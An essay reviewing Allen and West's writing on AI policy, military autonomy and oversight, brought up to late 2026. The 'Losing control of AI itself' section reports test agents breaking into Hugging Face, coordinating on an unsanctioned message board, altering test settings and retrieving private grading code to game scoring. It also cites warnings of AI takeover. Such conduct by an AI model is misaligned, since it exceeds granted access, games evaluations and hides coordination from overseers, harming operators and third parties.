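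Inspections would be much harder than they were for missiles. A satellite can count silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in software that makes one of them wait for approval. The owner could remove that software after the inspectors left. Allen and West call for site inspections but don't address this difficulty.

Allen and West do not resolve the tension between speed and human control. They warn that unless China and Russia take part in negotiations, democracies will be "self-constrained but adversaries are not", but they do not say whether America should then keep the human approval step even if it makes its forces slower. Husain described the same tension in 2017, when he told C4ISRNET that too little human control would compromise safety and too much would leave a side exposed to a faster enemy. He expected a person to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future,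 particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflicts, which leaves open whether a person would do so in a major war. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) still predicted minimal human control over most decisions. They also called for safer, more explainable AI, but reading explanations would slow those decisions down.

They could have answered by pointing to the Phalanx gun. A machine can act alone when seconds matter and the target is an incoming missile, while a person decides on attacks that may kill people. This would slow the response, but only where an error matters most.

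### The defence chapter's proposals

The defence chapter of *Turning Point* describes AI-guided nuclear weapons, drone swarms that overwhelm aircraft carriers, and hypersonic missiles that launch automatically when satellites detect a threat. West and Allen's proposals are more ordinary: investment in AI, better skills, stronger cybersecurity and export controls.

Allen and Husain argued in August 2018 that the Pentagon's purchasing rules were too slow for software. In 2017, Husain had given C4ISRNET a list of priorities for government money that included predictive maintenance and natural language understanding. SparkCognition had products in both fields. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems.

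Allen thought that technology was changing faster than the military could choose and educate its leaders, and that such gaps had led to strategic surprise. This argument is more persuasive than his general claim about speed, because a commander who does not understand a system cannot tell when to overrule it.

Export controls became a major part of American policy in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration later loosened some of the limits on chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms. West and Allen had warned in 2018 that algorithms could move quickly from civilian to military use. Export controls may affect American strength, but they do not determine when a machine may fire without human permission.

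### Military AI by late 2026

West and Allen wrote in 2018 of a raging debate over whether America would ever fight with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon had already adopted a policy on these weapons in 2012. Its directive, which it revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review most such weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Bateman and Manson (2026) report in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that some fully autonomous weapons were in testing by March 2026.

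Recent wars have only partly matched the forecasts. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Ukraine, Gaza and Iran among the conflicts in which forces have used AI. In Ukraine, both armies have fitted some drones with software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the pilot's link, much as Husain and Allen expected. Their forecast about population was less accurate. Ukraine lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers despite its drones.

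Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that officers mainly checked that the person was male. They believed the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database that analysts had to check against other intelligence. If the officers' account is right, human control was very weak even though a person approved every strike.

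Bateman and Manson's episode presents the war in Iran as America's first full-scale AI war. Key details remain secret, including which decisions the military has automated, so it is hard to say how close the war came to hyperwar. The public evidence from all three conflicts shows machines finding targets much faster, while people still choose the campaigns and approve many of the strikes.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not fit Allen's picture of a hesitant West and unhesitating rivals, because an American company asked for limits and its own government rejected them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to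 rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that an appeals court had upheld the designation two to one in September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The government's refusal does not prove that it plans to remove people from lethal decisions.

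China and the United States have taken small steps towards the talks Allen wanted. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to Allen and West's proposal on nuclear command. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) quotes China's broader wording, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

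"Involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who glances at it for 20 seconds. Without a written agreement, neither government has promised much or offered the inspections that Allen and West thought necessary.

### Losing control of AI itself

The 2018 report has a recommendation on "human oversight and control", but little in it would help anyone stop an AI system that was doing something its designers did not want. West and Allen take most of it from others. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that AI should obey the laws that apply to people, disclose that it is not human, and keep or reveal confidential information only with permission from its source. Guidelines from the IEEE, an engineers' association, included honesty, respect for human norms, and ways to limit the harm when a system fails.

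West and Allen's last example is a strange choice for a section on oversight. Researchers asked 1.3 million people whether a runaway driverless car should kill its passengers or pedestrians, and used the answers to automate such choices. This gives the public a say in advance, but nobody supervises the car. These ideas describe how a system should behave, but don't explain how to detect one that behaves otherwise or who could shut it down.

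In the July 2020 podcast, Allen or West called the fear of a malevolent robot that enslaves humanity "vastly overblown" and thought it would be "generations" before people had to worry. The transcript lists Allen as the speaker, but its speaker labels appear to be swapped in places. Both men emphasized nearer problems such as bias and safety, which was reasonable in 2020. They also suggested that programmers annotate their code at major decision points so that investigators could trace what went wrong. This would do little for a black box such as a large language model, which has no readable rules to annotate.

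The reason given for the long wait was the time AI would take to develop. Six years later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), adds that five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

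None of this required the malice of a film robot. The podcast's remark is not wrong about Hollywood, but it misled listeners about the danger, because software can escape its limits while pursuing a goal as ordinary as a test score. The agents also coordinated in large numbers, which makes it hard to rely on a person to watch each one.

Some experts now give very short timescales. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, on "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Others give a longer timescale, including the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should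 do next* (November 2026), published by Dwarkesh Patel.

METR's assessment of present models is less alarming, but not very reassuring. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), it tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than good safeguards, so more capable models would remove that protection.

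At the August 2020 webinar, Allen and West responded to fears of losing control by saying that people remain in charge of technology through laws, policies and regulations. California is now trying to use the law to exert that control. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack four months earlier was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

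## The 2020 book, its reviews and the fate of its proposals

In *Turning Point*, which Brookings' own press published on 28 July 2020, West and Allen again argue that people can control technology through laws. Their main claim is that public policy will decide whether AI does good or harm. In a webinar Brookings recorded that August, West called policy "the crucial variable" and warned that without the right action "we could go off the rails pretty quickly".

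This thesis is hard to test because anyone can credit a good outcome to good policy and blame a bad one on the lack of it. It works better as an argument about who should make decisions about technology. The book's first chapter, *What Is AI?* (West and Allen, 2020), describes how these decisions have passed from governments to private companies, and much of the rest of the book proposes ways for governments to take some of them back.

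### What changed after 2018

Five chapters of *Turning Point* cover health care, education, transport, e-commerce and defence. Three more deal with the techlash (the public and political reaction against technology companies), ethical safeguards and "responsible AI". Defence takes up 52 of the book's 220 pages of main text, more than transport and e-commerce combined. The chapter on responsible AI has only 34 pages for about 20 recommendations, and Pedro Robles and Daniel Mallinson (2023), who reviewed the book in *Science & Technology Studies*, found them specific but "limited in their depth".

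Criminal justice was one of the main sectors in the 2018 report, but in the book it gets only a short passage in the first chapter, mostly carried over from the report. The passage still presents Chicago's Strategic Subject List as a current example, although the police had stopped using it the year before. West and Allen add an argument from researchers at the AI Now Institute that unrepresentative crime data lead to inaccurate predictions and, eventually, civil rights violations.

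Robles and Mallinson thought criminal justice, which the book covers in about two pages, could have filled its own chapter. West's comments in the July 2020 Brookings podcast support their view. He called criminal justice the worst example of unethical AI he had seen, because of the racial bias in software that predicts who will reoffend.

West and Allen also wrote more favorably about regulation than they had in 2018, when they warned that rules for individual algorithms would limit innovation. In 2020 they told technology enthusiasts to drop "the outmoded mantra that regulation destroys innovation", a line Andy Fitch quoted when he interviewed West for the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog. West said at the webinar that clearer rules would help companies innovate. Allen was more cautious, and warned that a regulatory process could strangle innovation and investment if governments did not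 keep revising it.

### Launch interviews and reviews

Brookings staff conducted two of the most prominent launch interviews. Nicol Turner Lee, who moderated the webinar, joked that she had "two of my bosses" with her, and Benjamin Wittes ended the podcast by calling Allen and West "my two bosses". Turner Lee repeatedly urged viewers to buy the book. Wittes asked harder questions, including whether AI was too broad a subject for any coherent set of governing principles. West replied that society had to settle who decides, and should bring coders, ethicists and social scientists together. He described a process but left open what these groups should conclude.

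West also spoke to outsiders, including Fitch, the German Marshall Fund think tank and a Rhode Island news site. The publisher's page lists a Forbes review whose headline called the book an excellent introduction. Thomas Hemphill (2021) wrote the most detailed independent review, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He praised the book's research and coverage but called Allen "Martin" several times.

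Hemphill's complaint that West and Allen do not discuss the economic power and political influence of the technology industry is too strong. In the first chapter they write that some companies act as "proto-states", and they compare Facebook to a sovereign nation of over two billion people. Hemphill's own summary also includes their proposals to enforce existing law against anticompetitive practices and to reconsider the legal immunity of digital platforms. But they say much less about how to reduce the industry's power than about how to make companies behave well. When Fitch raised the dominance of a few e-commerce firms, West called for "a national conversation".

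### The techlash and the polls

The techlash chapter draws on Brookings' own opinion surveys. One, which West oversaw in May 2018, asked 1,535 American internet users how positive they were about AI. Brookings reported that 14 percent were very positive, 27 percent somewhat positive and 23 percent not very positive, while 36 percent did not know or gave no answer. Google, a Brookings donor, provided its survey platform for free.

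These figures are weak evidence of a backlash. Positive answers outnumbered "not very positive" ones by 41 to 23, and the survey offered no plainly negative answer, so a neutral person might have chosen "not very positive". GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* shows how much the wording matters. In GovAI's survey, 41 percent of Americans supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it and 28 percent did neither. A 2018 Gallup question about AI's effects on life and work split people 77 to 23 in AI's favour, with no neutral answers.

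Answers to the more specific questions in the Brookings survey support West and Allen better. Only 12 percent expected AI to create jobs, while 38 percent expected it to reduce them. Nearly half thought it would reduce privacy. Asked about government regulation of AI, 42 percent wanted it and 17 percent did not. In other Brookings surveys that Hemphill summarises, 61 percent were uncomfortable with robots and 61 percent would not ride in a self-driving car. Many Americans had no general opinion of AI but disliked particular things it might do.

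Some commentators thought the techlash was already over. RealClearPolicy published *COVID-19 Killed the 'Techlash'* (2020) two weeks after the book came out. Later surveys contradicted this view. According to Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector*, Americans' trust in the technology industry fell from 78 percent in 2012 to 57 percent in 2021. CSMaP's *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that confidence in these firms fell more between 2018 and 2021 than confidence in any other type of institution.

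By 2026 opinion of AI itself had soured in the United States. In an NBC News poll that March, 26 percent of registered voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. The comparison with 2018 is rough, because NBC questioned voters instead of internet users and let them give a negative answer, but a fall from 41 to 26 percent positive is probably too large for the wording alone to explain. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by To Vima, quotes the pollster Gregory Ferenstein: "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly". Globally, however, the share of people who expected more good than harm from AI rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, according to Stanford data cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

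Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have reassured Americans, including the young people to whom West and Allen dedicated their book. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* cites a September 2025 Pew survey in which adults under 30 had heard the most about AI and were also the most pessimistic about it.

In May 2025, West predicted a backlash that could reverse many of the AI industry's gains. At the time, technology executives were travelling with President Trump, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) cites a survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

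West also expected public anger to produce new regulation, but this prediction has held up less well. At the 2020 webinar, he and Allen forecast that if Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress, there would be a national privacy law, and perhaps new laws on competition and bias. Democrats won all three. Pearlstein recalls in *The inside story of how Congress failed to rein in Big Tech* that action had looked like "a good bet" when the new Congress met in 2021. That Congress passed no national privacy law and no major competition law for the industry.

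### Ethicists, review boards and annotated code

West and Allen want companies to hire ethicists, write codes of AI ethics, set up boards to review products before launch, annotate their software and keep audit trails. Most of these proposals come from West's 2018 Brookings paper, *How to address AI ethical dilemmas*. The measures are meant to work together. At a company that makes hiring software, the code of ethics might forbid racial discrimination, the ethicist would ask how the designers had checked for it, and the board could delay the launch until the designers had an answer. If something still went wrong, investigators could use the audit trail to find out who had made the important choices.

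Hemphill doubted that executives would treat any of this as more than advice. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board much like the ones West and Allen recommend. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Their resignations seem to have influenced Axon more than the vote did, which supports Hemphill's doubts. A board needs the power to stop a launch, but the boards West described at the webinar would have a chance to anticipate problems and no veto.

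West told Fitch that annotated code would let the public see the "value choices" in a program. This would work well for software that assigns pupils to schools, one of the book's examples. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give to living nearby and how much to reducing segregation. Parents could learn most of what they needed to know from a note explaining those weights.

Annotation works less well for a black box. American banks cannot legally use marital status in lending decisions, but West and Allen cite their colleague Aaron Klein's warning that an algorithm could spot a likely divorce from hotel, gift and restaurant bills. The designer could truthfully write that the program does not use marital status and still mislead readers. Annotation can record which data the designers chose, what they asked the program to predict and how many errors they accepted, but investigators would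 have to test the program with matched applications to find out what it learned.

Since much bias comes from the data, notes about the data would be more useful than notes about the code. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed such notes in 2018, calling them "datasheets" that record where a data set came from and whom it leaves out.

### Horizontal and vertical rules

Many of West and Allen's public proposals were circulating before the book came out, and there is no evidence that the later policies described below came from it.

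Allen and West want horizontal rules, which apply to every industry, alongside vertical rules for single sectors. West told Fitch that privacy needs a horizontal rule because privacy problems are similar in many businesses, and a weak company in one sector can expose people's data in others. He said a problem found only in health care or transport needs a vertical rule.

West's test partly answers Robles and Mallinson, who wrote that Allen and West call for a balance between innovation and regulation but do not say how to find it. A legislator can use the test to decide how many industries a rule should cover, but not how strict the rule should be. A privacy law for every industry could make companies ask permission for each use of personal data, or merely make them publish a policy that few people read. West went a little further in 2022, when Brookings published *Six Steps to Responsible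 AI in the Federal Government*. *Six Steps* says that pursuing one goal can hinder others, and recommends pilot projects and "sandboxes", where an organisation can try a system under controlled conditions. A pilot can measure a rule's drawbacks, but officials still have to decide which ones to accept.

The European Union adopted a largely horizontal AI Act in 2024, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring and credit. EU officials had set out the approach in February 2020, before *Turning Point* appeared. By December 2026 the United States had neither a general AI law nor a national privacy law. It still relied on vertical rules, such as those for medical and school records, and on a growing number of state laws.

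### AI impact assessments

An AI impact assessment is a written study, done before deployment, of a system's likely effects on people. West modelled the idea on the environmental impact statements that America adopted 50 years earlier. At the webinar he limited it to publicly financed AI that affects large numbers of people, "like millions of people". The organisation would describe the social and ethical consequences and how it might reduce the harm.

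The limit spares small projects the paperwork, but it also excludes some of the systems that most need a study. Chicago scored 400,000 people for its list, so the list might not have qualified. A private bank's lending software would not qualify however many customers the bank used it to assess. Another weakness of the environmental model is that American law requires agencies to study the damage a project would do, but not to choose the least damaging option.

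The federal government has adopted part of the idea. In March 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to complete impact assessments before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but his administration's replacement guidance that April kept the assessments for "high-impact" uses and allowed agencies to waive them. The requirement has lasted better than most of the book's proposals, but it covers only the government's own use of AI. A bill to require similar assessments from large companies, which senators first introduced in 2019, has never passed.

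### The Office of Technology Assessment

West and Allen want to restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise on AI and other new technologies. Congress closed the office in 1995, just as the internet was taking off. Its staff of about 140 studied technical questions for congressional committees and set out the options without recommending one. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, highlighted this proposal and the impact statements in its report on the book.

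The case for reopening the OTA is strong. Robles and Mallinson point out that AI companies know far more about their systems than the governments trying to regulate them do, and a legislator who relies on lobbyists for explanations will hear only some of the options. But West exaggerated when he told Fitch that America had lacked "any clear federal contribution" to these discussions since 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had carried out technology assessments since 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That year the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen its existing agencies instead of reopening the OTA.

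Congress has not restored the OTA, and a revived office would have trouble hiring. ASME's *The Brookings Institution Hosts Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Policymaking* describes a talk about the book in which West said the government lacked the staff to regulate AI on its own, partly because experts could earn up to a million dollars a year in industry. The old OTA partly avoided this problem by recruiting outside specialists to its advisory panels, but today many such specialists would work for the companies under study.

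### A national research cloud

In 2018 West and Allen asked for better access to data. In the book they also propose a national research "cloud" that would let academics use powerful computers remotely. A university team could then train or test a large model without buying thousands of chips.

Others had already made the proposal. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford called for a national research cloud in March 2020, and Li's praise for the book appears on the publisher's page. Members of Congress introduced a bill to plan one in June, a month before the book came out, and the bill became law in January 2021 as part of a defence act. The resulting task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.

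Only the pilot of the National AI Research Resource exists so far. It gives researchers computing power, part of which comes from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. That makes the scheme cheaper for taxpayers but leaves academics partly dependent on the industry they may want to criticise. Hemphill's point about economic power applies more to this arrangement than to the book's chapter on ethics.

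### Insurance and independent audits

West and Allen recommend third-party audits to reduce bias, in which an auditor from outside the company tests a system and reports how it affects different groups. West told Fitch that such audits could reveal problems early, especially alongside local pilots. West and Allen also recommend insurance for businesses and individuals against harm from AI.

Insurance could give companies a reason to pay for audits even if no law requires them. Suppose a company's hiring software has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a lawsuit that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer will charge somewhat more than that. If an audit halves the risk, the expected loss falls by $50,000. If the premium falls by the same amount and the audit costs $20,000, the company is $30,000 better off.

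In July 2023, New York City began to enforce a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An audit rule needs a public register of the systems it covers so that people can tell who has ignored it.

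Munich Re, a German insurer, has covered some failures of AI systems since 2018, and specialist firms have since entered the business. But in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. They had little claims history from which to estimate a figure like the 2 percent in the example. Car insurers can cover a million drivers because they don't all crash at the same time, but these insurers feared that one fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once.
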